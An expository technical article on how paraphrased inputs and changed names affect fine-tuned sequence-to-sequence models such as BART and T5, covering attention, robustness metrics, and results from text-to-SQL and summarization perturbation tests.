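# How paraphrased inputs and changed names affect fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence language models, and which training methods help

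## Sequence-to-sequence models and the input changes used to test them

A sequence-to-sequence language model is a neural network that reads one text and writes another. It can summarize a dialogue, list keyphrases for an abstract, or answer a question about a passage. The two best-known families are BART, from Facebook, and T5, from Google, both introduced in 2019. Developers first train such a model on a large body of general text (pre-training), then on examples of one task (fine-tuning). Even if the fine-tuned model does its task well, its output can still depend on details of the input that have no bearing on the right output.

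Jia, Tang and Zhu (2023), in *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues*, fine-tuned BART on SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 dialogues with reference summaries. They then ran it on two copies of a dialogue about Easter plans that differed only in the speakers' names. The summaries should have been identical except for the names, but one contained "She will bring eggs", while the other contained "Ethie is off on Friday" and mentioned a participant missing from the first.

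### How an encoder-decoder writes its output

BART and T5 are both Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. In the original Transformer, an encoder processes the whole input at once, and a decoder then produces the output one piece at a time.

Sequence-to-sequence models read text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are single tokens, and the tokenizer, the software that splits up the text, breaks rarer words into fragments. BART's tokenizer treats "John" as one token and "Robinson" as two, "Rob" and "inson". Replacing John with Robinson therefore adds one token at every mention and shifts the text after it. Since Jia and colleagues cut off their inputs after 1,024 tokens, a long dialogue can also lose slightly more of its ending.

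The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (six in the original Transformer, twelve in the large version of BART). In each layer, self-attention adds to every vector a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the input, so the vector for "she" can include information from a name three lines earlier. The last layer outputs one vector per input token, and these vectors are called the encoder states. Each state depends on the entire input, so changing a name also changes the states of the words around it.

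The decoder starts from a marker and adds one token per step. At each step it applies self-attention to the tokens it has already written, and then cross-attention, which connects it to the input. The decoder's current vector supplies a query $q$. Every encoder state $j$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight on input token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

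where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the decoder receives the mixture $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they work as a soft selection of the parts of the input that matter for the next word. Further arithmetic turns the result into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In the simplest procedure the most probable token joins the output, and the next step begins.

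Small differences can grow because each step takes the earlier output as input. If a new name changes the third token, all later tokens are generated from a different beginning. In a pilot with BART, Jia and colleagues compared renamed copies of the same dialogue and found that cross-attention differed about 1.5 times as much where the outputs differed as where they agreed. The encoder's self-attention showed no such gap. This suggests that names affect the output through cross-attention, but the result is a correlation, so the shifted attention may only accompany the new summary rather than cause it.

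### What pre-training and fine-tuning add

BART is pre-trained to reconstruct corrupted text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced random spans of each document, three tokens long on average, with a single mask per span until 30% of the tokens were masked. They also shuffled the sentences. They then trained the decoder to assign high probability to each token of the original document. Because one mask can stand for several tokens or none, the model has to predict how many tokens are missing as well as which ones. Of the types of corruption they compared, masking spans gave the most consistent results. Shuffling sentences or rotating the document to begin at a random token gave poor results when used alone.

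Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, pre-trained T5 by removing 15% of the tokens from its training text and having it produce only the missing pieces, which saves computation. For example, in the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week," the encoder receives one marker in place of "for inviting" and another in place of "last". The decoder has to write the first marker, "for inviting", the second marker, "last", and a closing marker. The training text was about 750 gigabytes of filtered English web pages. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that, as a result, a T5 model with only this pre-training has never been trained on ordinary input without markers or to write an ordinary sentence as output.

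So fine-tuning has a good deal to supply. It continues the training on pairs of an input $x$ and a correct output $y$, and adjusts the model's weights to lower

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

the penalty for giving low probability to each correct next token. For T5 the developers also put a short label in front of the input, such as "translate English to German:". In this stage the model picks up what the task wants: how long a summary is, which facts go into it, that a semicolon separates two keyphrases. How much it still owes to pre-training depends on the amount of task data. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, Raffel and colleagues' model matched the reference answer exactly 80.9% of the time, against 50.3% for the same architecture with no pre-training. On English-to-French translation, where examples abound, the two were level. SAMSum, with 14,732 training dialogues,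 is far closer to the first situation.

The formula scores each pair separately, without comparing the outputs for two versions of the same dialogue, so a model can reach a low penalty while its output still depends on which name each person has. If a particular name or phrase happens to predict the right output in the training examples, fine-tuning will strengthen that link along with the useful ones.

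### Paraphrases and three kinds of name change

To find such links, researchers use perturbations, which are controlled changes to a test input. They run the finished model on the original and altered inputs and check whether the output changes when it should not. Whether a result counts as a failure depends on how the change affected the input's meaning.

A paraphrase rewords the input and keeps its meaning. In *Rethinking Model Selection and Decoding for Keyphrase Generation*, Wu, Ahmad and Chang (2023) changed the paper title "a variant of parallel plane sweep algorithm for multicore systems" to "a modified parallel plane sweep algorithm for multicore systems". A robust keyphrase model should list the same phrases for both. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers, and told it to keep the spelling of named entities so that the paraphrases would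 not also change names. Machine paraphrases keep the meaning only roughly. In one of their pairs, "techniques" in the original became "a novel approach" in the paraphrase, which is a larger claim.

Paraphrase tests change the wording of a model's input after fine-tuning. Raffel and colleagues instead varied the wording of T5's task labels before fine-tuning and saw little effect. Their result suggests that T5 can learn different wordings about equally well, but it doesn't show what happens when the wording changes afterwards.

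Alias substitution replaces a name or term with another name for the same thing, such as an abbreviation or a synonym. In an example from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), the question is who one meets at the gates of heaven. The original passage has the gates "guarded by Saint Peter", and the altered passage replaces that name with "Simon Peter". Either name is then a correct answer. Wu and colleagues are stricter with keyphrases. They put a variant of the phrase into the abstract and look for that variant in the output, because it is the form now in the text. Some aliases fit badly in their new sentences. Longpre and colleagues took theirs from the public database Wikidata, and human graders found 86% of the altered passages fluent, against 98% of the originals. When the graders marked the answer in the passage, they chose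 the expected one in 80% of the altered cases and 91% of the originals. Some errors on such a test therefore come from the test itself rather than the model.

Consistent renaming gives a person or thing a different name throughout the input. For example, "Ann told Ben she would be late" becomes "Ruth told Carl she would be late". If a robust summarizer writes "Ann will be late" for the first sentence, it should write "Ruth will be late" for the second. For a renaming $r$ and a model $M$, $M(r(x))$ should equal $r(M(x))$, meaning that renaming and then summarizing should give the same text as summarizing and then renaming. Researchers can check this by restoring the original names in the output for the renamed input and comparing it with the output for the original input.

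Renaming is a valid test only if it is one-to-one, so that two people don't merge into one, and if the names carry no information from outside the text. Speakers' names in a chat usually carry none, but the name of a city in a travel guide does. For that reason, Jia and colleagues renamed only the speakers and left names mentioned in the conversation unchanged. For summaries, they also kept each speaker's gender so that the pronouns stayed correct.

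Answer replacement, like renaming, swaps one name for another, but it also changes a fact. Longpre and colleagues take the sentence "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", replace Germany with Taiwan, and ask whom the US fought in the First World War. The robust answer is "Taiwan", but the model in their illustration still answered "Germany".

A paraphrase or an alias substitution preserves the input's meaning, so the old output remains correct. A consistent renaming also preserves the meaning, but any old name in the output must be changed to the new one. After an answer replacement, the old output counts as a mistake even if it is factually true. Longpre and colleagues have in mind systems that are supposed to answer from a document they look up, often about matters that have changed since the model's training. A model that answers from memory is unreliable for this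 purpose, even when its memory is correct.

### Where these models stand in late 2026

Most large general-purpose models today are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers processes the prompt and the reply as one continuous text. According to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), such models were the less popular kind until the release of GPT-3 turned the field towards them. The survey in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) finds few encoder-decoders left outside the T5 family.

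In July 2025, however, Google added T5Gemma to that family. *T5Gemma* (Zhang, Suganthan and Hora, 2025) presents the model as a return to a design that had received little attention even though T5 was still popular in practical applications. For T5Gemma 2, released that December, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025, *T5Gemma 2*) copied the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, into both an encoder and a decoder. They then continued pre-training on about two trillion tokens, mostly by having the model fill in missing spans. The model comes in three sizes, with 270 million, one billion or four billion parameters (adjustable weights) in each half, and its decoder merges self-attention and cross-attention into one operation. After light fine-tuning, the largest version averaged 62.5 on tests with long inputs, against 50.1 for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It has nearly twice as many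 parameters as that model, so the gain cannot be attributed to the architecture alone.

Interest in the design goes beyond Google. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models that fill in blocks of text by gradual unmasking, splitting the network into encoder and decoder uses pre-training compute more efficiently than the usual decoder-only form. Other developers reuse parts of T5-type models. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes using T5's encoder to turn texts into vectors for search, and *i1* (2026) uses T5Gemma encoders to process prompts for image generation.

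Complete encoder-decoder models are now used mainly as small components, each for one narrow task. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) tested them on turning database facts into sentences. On one benchmark, a fine-tuned T5-large with 770 million parameters scored 58.6 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written references. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters and a few examples in its prompt, scored 53.7, and GPT-5 mini scored 51.9. In earlier studies, the gap had been tens of points. Human checkers found factual errors in a similar share of the fine-tuned and prompted outputs, but the fine-tuned model garbled or dropped facts, while the prompted one added unsupported detail.

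Using T5Gemma 2 in this way still requires fine-tuning, as with BART and T5 in 2019. Google released only the pre-trained versions and, in its announcement, *T5Gemma 2*, left developers to train them further for specific tasks.

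## How the loss of performance is measured

A perturbation test scores a model on both the original and the altered inputs. Researchers calculate the loss of performance from these two scores in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models looks more robust. This choice matters most when the models have different scores on the original inputs, as large and small models usually do.

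### Drops in accuracy

Suppose a test has $N$ items, each in an original and an altered version, and every output is either right or wrong. Let $n_0$ be the number of originals that the model gets right, $n_1$ the number of altered inputs that it gets right, and $n_{01}$ the number of items that it gets right in both versions. Accuracy before the perturbation is $A_0 = n_0/N$, and accuracy after it is $A_1 = n_1/N$. Then

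$$\text{absolute drop} = A_0 - A_1, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0},$$

$$\text{relative robustness accuracy} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_0}.$$

The absolute drop is the loss in score, in percentage points, and the relative drop is that loss as a share of the starting score. Relative robustness accuracy is the share of originally right answers that stay right after the input is changed. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for models that turn a question into SQL, the language of database queries. *StabilityBench* (2026) uses its complement, the share of originally right answers that become wrong.

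In the following invented example, two models answer 1,000 questions and then a paraphrase of each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals right | 800 | 600 |
| Paraphrases right | 700 | 520 |
| Right in both versions | 660 | 480 |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Relative robustness accuracy | 82.5% | 80% |

Model B loses fewer points than Model A, but it started with a lower score and loses a larger share of it. The absolute drop, in points, measures how many extra errors rewording causes. For comparing models with different starting scores, *PromptRobust* (2023) recommends the relative drop because absolute drops may not be comparable across models and tasks.

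The relative drop can mislead when researchers compute it for each item and then average the results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a drop of 87.5%. The reverse change, from 0.1 to 0.8, is a drop of minus 700%. The two changes are equal and opposite, but their average suggests a large improvement. If the original score is zero and the new one is not, the relative drop is undefined. *PromptRobust* and *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) avoid most of these problems by adding up the scores over the whole test set before dividing.

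The drop in accuracy is a net figure. Model A lost 140 of its right answers on the paraphrases and gained 40 new ones, so the absolute drop of 100 items does not show the gains. With enough gains, accuracy can stay level while many answers change. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, tested this on 1,126 items in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of BERT, an encoder-only model, rose slightly on the paraphrases, from 72.1% to 72.6%, but its prediction changed on 9.5% of the items. They therefore report the share of changed predictions instead of the drop in accuracy.

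Relative robustness accuracy reflects correct answers lost to rewording, but not changes to answers that were wrong at the start. In the same experiment RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, changed 5.5% of its right predictions and 20.9% of its wrong ones. Whether the larger figure matters depends on how the model is used. A wrong answer that becomes right after rewording does no harm in itself, but it shows that the wording decided the result.

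### Paraphrastic consistency

These measures all treat the original wording as the standard, though it is only one of the wordings that the test's writer could have chosen. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024), each problem comes with a group of paraphrases instead, about eight on average. Let $\theta$ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. Paraphrastic consistency is the chance that the model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem, averaged over problems:

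$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right].$$

A model with 80% accuracy can have a $P_C$ between 0.68 and 1. $P_C$ is 1 if the model gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the others, in which case wording plays no part in its errors. If it instead gets 80% of the paraphrases right for each problem, $P_C$ is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. Its errors then depend only on wording, since every problem is equally hard for it.

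Real models fall between these extremes, and a formula for variance locates them. With $A$ for the accuracy over all paraphrases, the variance of correctness is $A(1-A)$. It splits into a part that arises within groups of paraphrases, $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$, and a part that arises from differences between problems. Because $P_C = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$, the share due to wording is

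$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)} = \frac{1-P_C}{2A(1-A)}.$$

$s$ is a share of variance, but it can also be expressed in terms of errors. If a model gets a problem wrong, the chance that it gets another wording of that problem right is $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]/(1-A)$. If wording were the only thing that mattered, that chance would equal $A$, so $s$ is the actual chance divided by $A$. On one of the four datasets of Srikanth and colleagues, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6% and a $P_C$ of 90.1%, so $s$ was about 38%, and about one error in three would become a right answer under another wording.

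A model that is reliably wrong still scores well on consistency, so consistency should be reported with accuracy. On another of the datasets, a simple word-based classifier had a consistency of 100% but an accuracy of 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. Of the two invented models, B is also more consistent partly because it is often wrong. It is right twice or wrong twice on 840 questions, compared with 820 for A, but it gets 360 questions wrong in both versions. If each model's accuracy is averaged over both versions, wording accounts for 48% of the variance for A and 32% for B. B therefore does better on consistency, share of variance and absolute drop, while A does better on relative drop and relative robustness accuracy.

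A study with many paraphrases per question can also count the questions that a model gets right in every wording, or in at least one. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report both counts for 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT families, and call the difference between them the reliability gap. Part of this gap depends on the number of wordings tested. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each of five wordings correctly, it gets all five right only 59% of the time and at least one right almost always. The gap therefore widens as researchers add paraphrases, so gaps measured with different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable.

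### Lists, summaries and other generated text

These measures all require judging each output right or wrong. For database queries, a program can still do this by running the model's query and checking whether it returns the correct result. Chang and colleagues rely mainly on this check, called execution accuracy, because comparing the model's query with the correct one clause by clause ignores specific values such as names and numbers.

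A short answer in words is already harder to mark. Longpre and colleagues scored their question-answering model by exact match, which requires the model's answer to equal the expected string after minor clean-up. They looked at 40 answers that this scoring had counted as neither the original name nor its alias. In 40% of them, the model had given a form of the original answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Much of the apparent instability under alias substitution therefore came from the marking.

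For lists, such as the keyphrases of an article, the usual measure is recall. If $Y$ is the set of correct phrases and $P$ the set that the model produces, recall is

$$\frac{|P \cap Y|}{|Y|}.$$

Wu and colleagues reduce words to their stems before matching, so a plural matches its singular. They then compute absolute and relative drops in recall rather than accuracy. Recall suits a test in which researchers replace a phrase and look for the replacement in the output, but it does not penalize unnecessary phrases. A model that responds to unfamiliar wording by listing more phrases could maintain its recall while its list gets worse.

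In their results, the absolute and relative drops rank two models differently. After alias substitution, the recall of BART-large fell from 0.476 to 0.410, and that of KeyBART, a BART model with extra pre-training on keyphrases, fell from 0.463 to 0.398. KeyBART has the smaller absolute drop (0.065 against 0.066), and BART-large has the smaller relative drop (13.9% against 14.2%). Both differences are so small that the models are best treated as tied on either measure.

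Researchers usually score summaries by their overlap with a reference written by a person. ROUGE-2, for example, counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, so it can give a wrong summary a high score and a correct one a low score. If the reference is "Ann will bring eggs", the summary "Ben will bring eggs" shares two of its three word pairs and scores 0.67, although it names the wrong person. "Ann is bringing the eggs" is correct but shares no pairs and scores 0. BERTScore penalizes rewording less because it compares vectors for the words instead of the words themselves.

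Either score can also compare two outputs with each other. In their renaming tests, Jia and colleagues measure both how much the outputs for renamed copies of a dialogue differ from one another and how much their scores against the reference vary. Comparing outputs needs no reference and reveals changes that a stable average would hide. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models* (2023) points out that similar outputs are sufficient for robustness but not necessary, since a dialogue can have several good summaries. It therefore also checks whether the summary still contains the important information in the reference and whether the altered dialogue supports what the summary says. If a model writes the same bad summary for both inputs, only these two checks can reveal that it is bad.

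### Whether the altered inputs keep their meaning

Measuring a drop in performance assumes that the correct output stays correct after the input is changed. For Dr.Spider, Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to paraphrase 100 questions five times each. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the meaning, because a small change to a question can call for a different SQL query. They then generated paraphrases with a 66-billion-parameter language model and removed many with automatic filters. Three people with SQL expertise reviewed the rest and accepted 63%, judging both the meaning and whether the paraphrase was of the intended type. Because the filters had already removed some bad paraphrases, the 63% is not evidence that the model paraphrased better than the crowdworkers.

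The rejected paraphrases never entered the test, so these percentages measure how much material the reviewers discarded. The remaining paraphrases are better, though not perfect. On a sample that all three reviewers marked, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chang and colleagues give an example of a crowd paraphrase that changes "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" to "Show the number of airlines that have at least ten flights". The correct answer to the new question is a number, while the original question asks for a list of airlines.

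Longpre and colleagues checked a sample of their passages but left the rest of the set as it was. Their graders scored 91% on the originals and 80% after alias substitution, a relative drop of 12%, so a model that loses 12% on this test loses no more than the graders did. This figure is rough, because the graders were the researchers themselves and each sample had only 80 to 100 passages. With samples that small, the measured gap of 11 points is consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 21.

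Simple arithmetic shows how invalid items inflate a drop. Let $u$ be the share of altered inputs whose right output has changed, and suppose that the model, reading them correctly, gives the new output and so gets no credit. If its relative drop on the valid items is $r$, the measured drop is

$$r' = r + u(1-r).$$

Even for a perfectly robust model, where $r$ is 0, the test shows a drop of $u$. If 5% of the paraphrases for Model A were invalid, its true relative drop would be 7.9% instead of 12.5%. Small drops are the most doubtful. In the paraphrase test of Wu and colleagues, the recall of BART-large fell by 2.3%, which a few invalid paraphrases in every hundred would be enough to explain. KeyBART's recall fell by 12.6% on the same paraphrases, which is far too much to explain this way.

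Invalid items in a poorly checked test also distort comparisons between models. They add nearly the same amount to every model's relative drop, so the ranking stays the same. But they bias the absolute drop against more accurate models, which lose more points because they had answered more of the affected items correctly. A model that overlooks the changed meaning and repeats its old answer even gets credit for it.

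The problem is worst when an algorithm searches for alterations that make the model fail, because it readily finds ones that change the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which such an algorithm turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and counted the model's changed verdict on the film as an error. After Morris and colleagues tightened the requirements on meaning and grammar, the algorithm's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, though part of that fall must come from the smaller choice of permitted changes rather than the removal of invalid items. Ordinary paraphrase tests don't select for failure, so they contain fewer invalid items. Verma and colleagues removed 4% of the paraphrased items from their entailment test because the old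 label no longer fitted, even though crowdworkers had approved the sentences.

Strict checking can also exclude valid paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with a language-model judge and a program that tests whether each version implies the other. People who checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing. Srikanth and colleagues found this kind of implication test too strict because it rejects free rewordings that leave the answer unchanged, so they checked their paraphrases by hand, with an agreement of 0.81. On three of their four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, which differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. A test made only of closely matched machine paraphrases can therefore understate how much a model's answers depend on the way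 people write.

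## Tests with paraphrased inputs

The most detailed evidence on how rewording affects fine-tuned generative models comes from tests where the model turns a question into a database query, because a program can check each query. The main tests date from 2021 to 2023, when fine-tuned T5 models were among the best systems for the task. These models lost little accuracy when questions were reworded in general, but a lot when the rewording changed the few words that refer to a column or an entry in the database.

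### Nine ways to reword a database question

Chang and colleagues built Dr.Spider from Spider, a collection of English questions about many databases, each paired with a correct SQL query. The model receives a question and the names of the database's tables and columns, and the test databases do not appear in training. The people who wrote Spider's questions knew SQL and could see the database, so their wording often matches the column names. A model fine-tuned on these questions can do well by looking for column names in the question, but this stops working when users choose their own words.

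To find out what words such users choose, Chang and colleagues gave their crowdworkers only a short description of each database, not its full list of columns. They then compared the valid paraphrases with the SQL queries. For example, a correct query for "What are the names of conductors whose nationalities are not 'USA'?" is

`SELECT name FROM conductor WHERE nationality != 'USA'`

This query contains two columns (`name` and `nationality`), a value stored in the database (`USA`) and SQL keywords such as `SELECT`. Eight of the nine kinds of paraphrase change the words in the question that correspond to a keyword, a column or a value. The ninth changes only other words and serves as a control.

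Chang and colleagues used OPT, a language model from Meta, to write each kind of paraphrase. They gave it an instruction, five human examples of that kind, a new question and the words to change, and had it write 20 paraphrases. Before the expert review, a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another removed paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, and a rule-based program removed those of the wrong kind. Crowdworkers found the remaining paraphrases about as clear and fluent as Spider's own questions, so awkward English is unlikely to explain the models' errors.

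The table shows execution accuracy, in percent, on the original questions and on their paraphrases. T5-3B is a T5 model with about three billion parameters, fine-tuned on Spider's ordinary training questions. PICARD is the same kind of model with two additions, and was the best system on Spider at the time. The rows run from the smallest to the largest drop in T5-3B's accuracy.

| What the paraphrase changes | Example | Questions | T5-3B | PICARD |
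|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column, implied by an attribute | "worked the greatest number of year" → "worked the longest" | 119 | 53.8 → 52.1 | 58.8 → 56.3 |
| Keyword, implied by the phrasing | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 399 | 82.2 → 76.9 | 85.0 → 82.7 |
| Only the rest of the sentence (control) | "What is the average" → "Show me your data on the average" | 2,819 | 71.4 → 66.0 | 79.6 → 78.3 |
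| Keyword, replaced by a synonym | "the highest number of flights" → "the most flights" | 953 | 68.3 → 60.3 | 72.6 → 66.3 |
| Column, implied by a value | "own cats as pets" → "own cats" | 304 | 66.1 → 50.0 | 82.9 → 69.4 |
| Column, replaced by a synonym | "whose hometown is not" → "who were not born in" | 563 | 63.1 → 46.5 | 71.0 → 57.2 |
| Column, implied by the phrasing | "the name of teachers aged" → "which teachers are aged" | 579 | 76.7 → 59.6 | 86.9 → 64.9 |
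| Several of these at once | "students who are older than 20" → "students over 20" | 1,351 | 67.8 → 47.0 | 74.4 → 57.1 |
| Value, replaced by a synonym | "USA" → "US" | 506 | 64.0 → 35.8 | 72.5 → 53.0 |

On average over the nine kinds, T5-3B fell from 68.2% to 54.9% and PICARD from 76.0% to 65.0%, relative drops of 19.5% and 14.5%. Smaller T5 models had larger relative drops. These averages weight every kind equally, but weighting every question equally changes little, with T5-3B losing 12 points instead of 13.

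PICARD adds both a link between the question and the database's contents and a program that checks the unfinished query at each decoding step, rejecting any token that would make it invalid SQL. With the link alone, T5-3B's accuracy fell from 70.3% on the original questions to 58.9% on the reworded ones. Adding the checker raised accuracy by about six points on both, so the drop barely changed. The checker doesn't reject a query that uses the wrong column, because that query is still valid SQL.

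On the control paraphrases, T5-3B loses 5.4 points and PICARD only 1.3. PICARD still answers 96% of the control questions that it had answered correctly before, which suggests that few of these paraphrases changed the question's meaning. Replacing a column word with a synonym lowers T5-3B's score about three times as much as the control does, and replacing a value lowers it about five times as much. T5-3B loses less than two points on the group that implies a column by an attribute, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on much because the group has only 119 questions and the model gets about half of them wrong in either version.

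PICARD loses the most accuracy, 22 points, on questions that imply a column without naming it. For example, "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33" does not mention names, so the model has to infer that the answer should list the `name` column. When another such question asked who had won, PICARD returned the winners' ages. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because a list of teachers' ID numbers also answers "which teachers", but execution accuracy counts it as wrong. The reviewers saw each paraphrase beside its correct query, so they could confirm that the two matched without noticing that other queries would also fit.

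Another part of Dr.Spider supports the view that the models depend on matching words. Chang and colleagues changed what a question asks while keeping to phrases common in Spider's training data, such as changing "from the oldest to the youngest" to "from the youngest to the oldest". The correct query changes too, yet T5-3B's accuracy barely moved, from 70.9% to 69.5%. So the model handles a new meaning in familiar words better than the same meaning in unfamiliar words. When they left the question alone and renamed a column, for instance from `country` to `nation`, T5-3B's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 41.6%. A mismatch between the question and the column name lowers accuracy by a similar amount whether the question or the column was reworded.

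### Value synonyms and links to the database

A value synonym is an alias that replaces a stored value in a paraphrased question. This substitution is especially damaging because SQL compares stored values literally. If the question says "US" and the model copies this into its query, the condition becomes `nationality != 'US'`. A conductor listed as `USA` satisfies that condition, so the query returns the Americans the user wanted to exclude. The query is otherwise correct and runs without an error message.

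The input to the basic T5-3B contains column names but no database contents, so it doesn't show how the database spells the country. With linking, a program compares the words of the question with the database entries before the model runs, and writes any matching entry next to its column's name in the input. `USA` then appears beside `nationality`, and the model can copy the right spelling. Accuracy on value synonyms fell from 68.6% to 46.4% with linking and from 64.0% to 35.8% without it, relative drops of 32% and 44%.

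The remaining loss is large because the program looks for similar strings. It can connect "US" with `USA`, but it has no basis for connecting forms that share few letters.

Exact match, which here compares queries clause by clause and ignores values, helps to locate the benefit of linking. When a synonym replaces a value in the question, T5-3B keeps 67.2% of its correct queries on this measure without linking and 66.2% with it. Linking therefore helps the model write the value but not choose the columns. With or without linking, about a third of the previously correct queries go wrong somewhere other than the value, although only a value in the question has changed.

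Linking also helps when a question identifies a column only by one of its values. If a question says "own cats" without "as pets", the entry `cat` beside the pet-type column helps the model find that column, and T5-3B's relative robustness accuracy rises from 68.7% to 78.1%. Accuracy on the same measure falls from 89.1% to 83.1% when an attribute implies the column, and from 74.5% to 71.9% when the question's phrasing implies it. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learns to rely on value matches to choose columns and does worse when there is no match.

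### Synonyms alone: Spider-Syn

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (2021) had earlier tested one part of this effect. Its test set, Spider-Syn, replaces the words in Spider's questions that refer to tables and columns with hand-picked synonyms. Although the substitutions are not designed to find each model's worst case, every model trained only on Spider lost about 20% to 30% in accuracy. The exact-match accuracy of RAT-SQL, an encoder-decoder designed for text-to-SQL and built here on BERT, fell from 69.7% to 48.2%.

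Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generalizable and Robust Text-to-SQL Parsing*, trained T5 on Spider and ran it on the same questions. T5-3B fell from 71.6% to 59.4%, a drop of about 12 points, while RAT-SQL had dropped 21.5 points from nearly the same starting score. They take this as a sign that models designed specifically for Spider overfit to it. But T5-3B is also much larger than the BERT model used in RAT-SQL, so its smaller drop could be due to its size, its less specialised design, or both.

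Gao and colleagues also report that T5-3B scored 63.2% on Spider-Realistic, a set that removes or paraphrases explicit mentions of column names. This isn't directly comparable with the 71.6% on Spider, because Spider-Realistic contains only a selection of the more complex questions, which are harder even in their original wording.

### Paraphrased sentences in news articles

Rewording also lowers summarizers' scores, though overlap scores are harder to interpret than execution accuracy. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) paraphrased only the article sentences most relevant to the summary. For each sentence of the human reference summary, they found the article sentence with the most similar vocabulary, giving rare words more weight. They paraphrased those sentences with Llama 2, Meta's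 13-billion-parameter decoder-only model, and left the rest of the article unchanged.

They mainly tested decoder-only models that summarize on instruction, but also fine-tuned versions of BART and of PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder that Google pre-trained for summarization. The table gives the relative change in ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs, on their four datasets.

| Dataset | Sentences per reference summary | BART | PEGASUS | Llama 2 |
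|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 3.8 | −33.7% | −34.6% | −21.2% |
| News (collected for fake-news detection) | 1.0 | −21.9% | −22.7% | −28.4% |
| Reddit (personal posts) | 1.4 | −15.4% | −22.4% | −13.1% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 1.0 | −5.6% | −4.8% | −8.1% |

BART loses six times as much on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum, although both consist of news articles. The number of paraphrased sentences, up to about four in a CNN/DailyMail article and one in an XSum article, seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. BART loses 22% on the News set, whose summaries are as short as XSum's. When Askari and colleagues paraphrased three sentences instead of one in 2,000 XSum articles, Llama 2's loss grew only from 5.9% to 8.3%.

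Copying is a more likely explanation. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail reuse much of the articles' wording, so a model fine-tuned on them learns to copy. XSum's references restate the story in a single new sentence, often with facts from several places in the article, and a model fine-tuned on them depends less on how any one sentence is worded. Copying a paraphrased sentence lowers ROUGE-2 even if the summary is correct. In one article, Llama 2 changed "none developed the deadly virus" to "none of them contracted the fatal infection". The two clauses share no pair of adjacent words, so if the reference contains the first and BART copies the second, the copied clause adds nothing to BART's ROUGE-2 score.

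Two other results fit this explanation, though Askari and colleagues did not test it directly. BART's BERTScore, which penalizes rewording less than ROUGE does, fell by only 0.7% on CNN/DailyMail and 0.2% on XSum. This is weak evidence, because BERTScore varies within a narrow range and even poor summaries score fairly high. Ratings by students, who judged summaries by four decoder-only models on XSum and Reddit, are more informative. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, relevance fell from 3.27 to 3.12 out of 5 and coherence from 3.46 to 3.39, while the share of faithful summaries stayed at 78%. However, the students did not rate any summaries by BART or any of CNN/DailyMail articles, where ROUGE-2 fell most.

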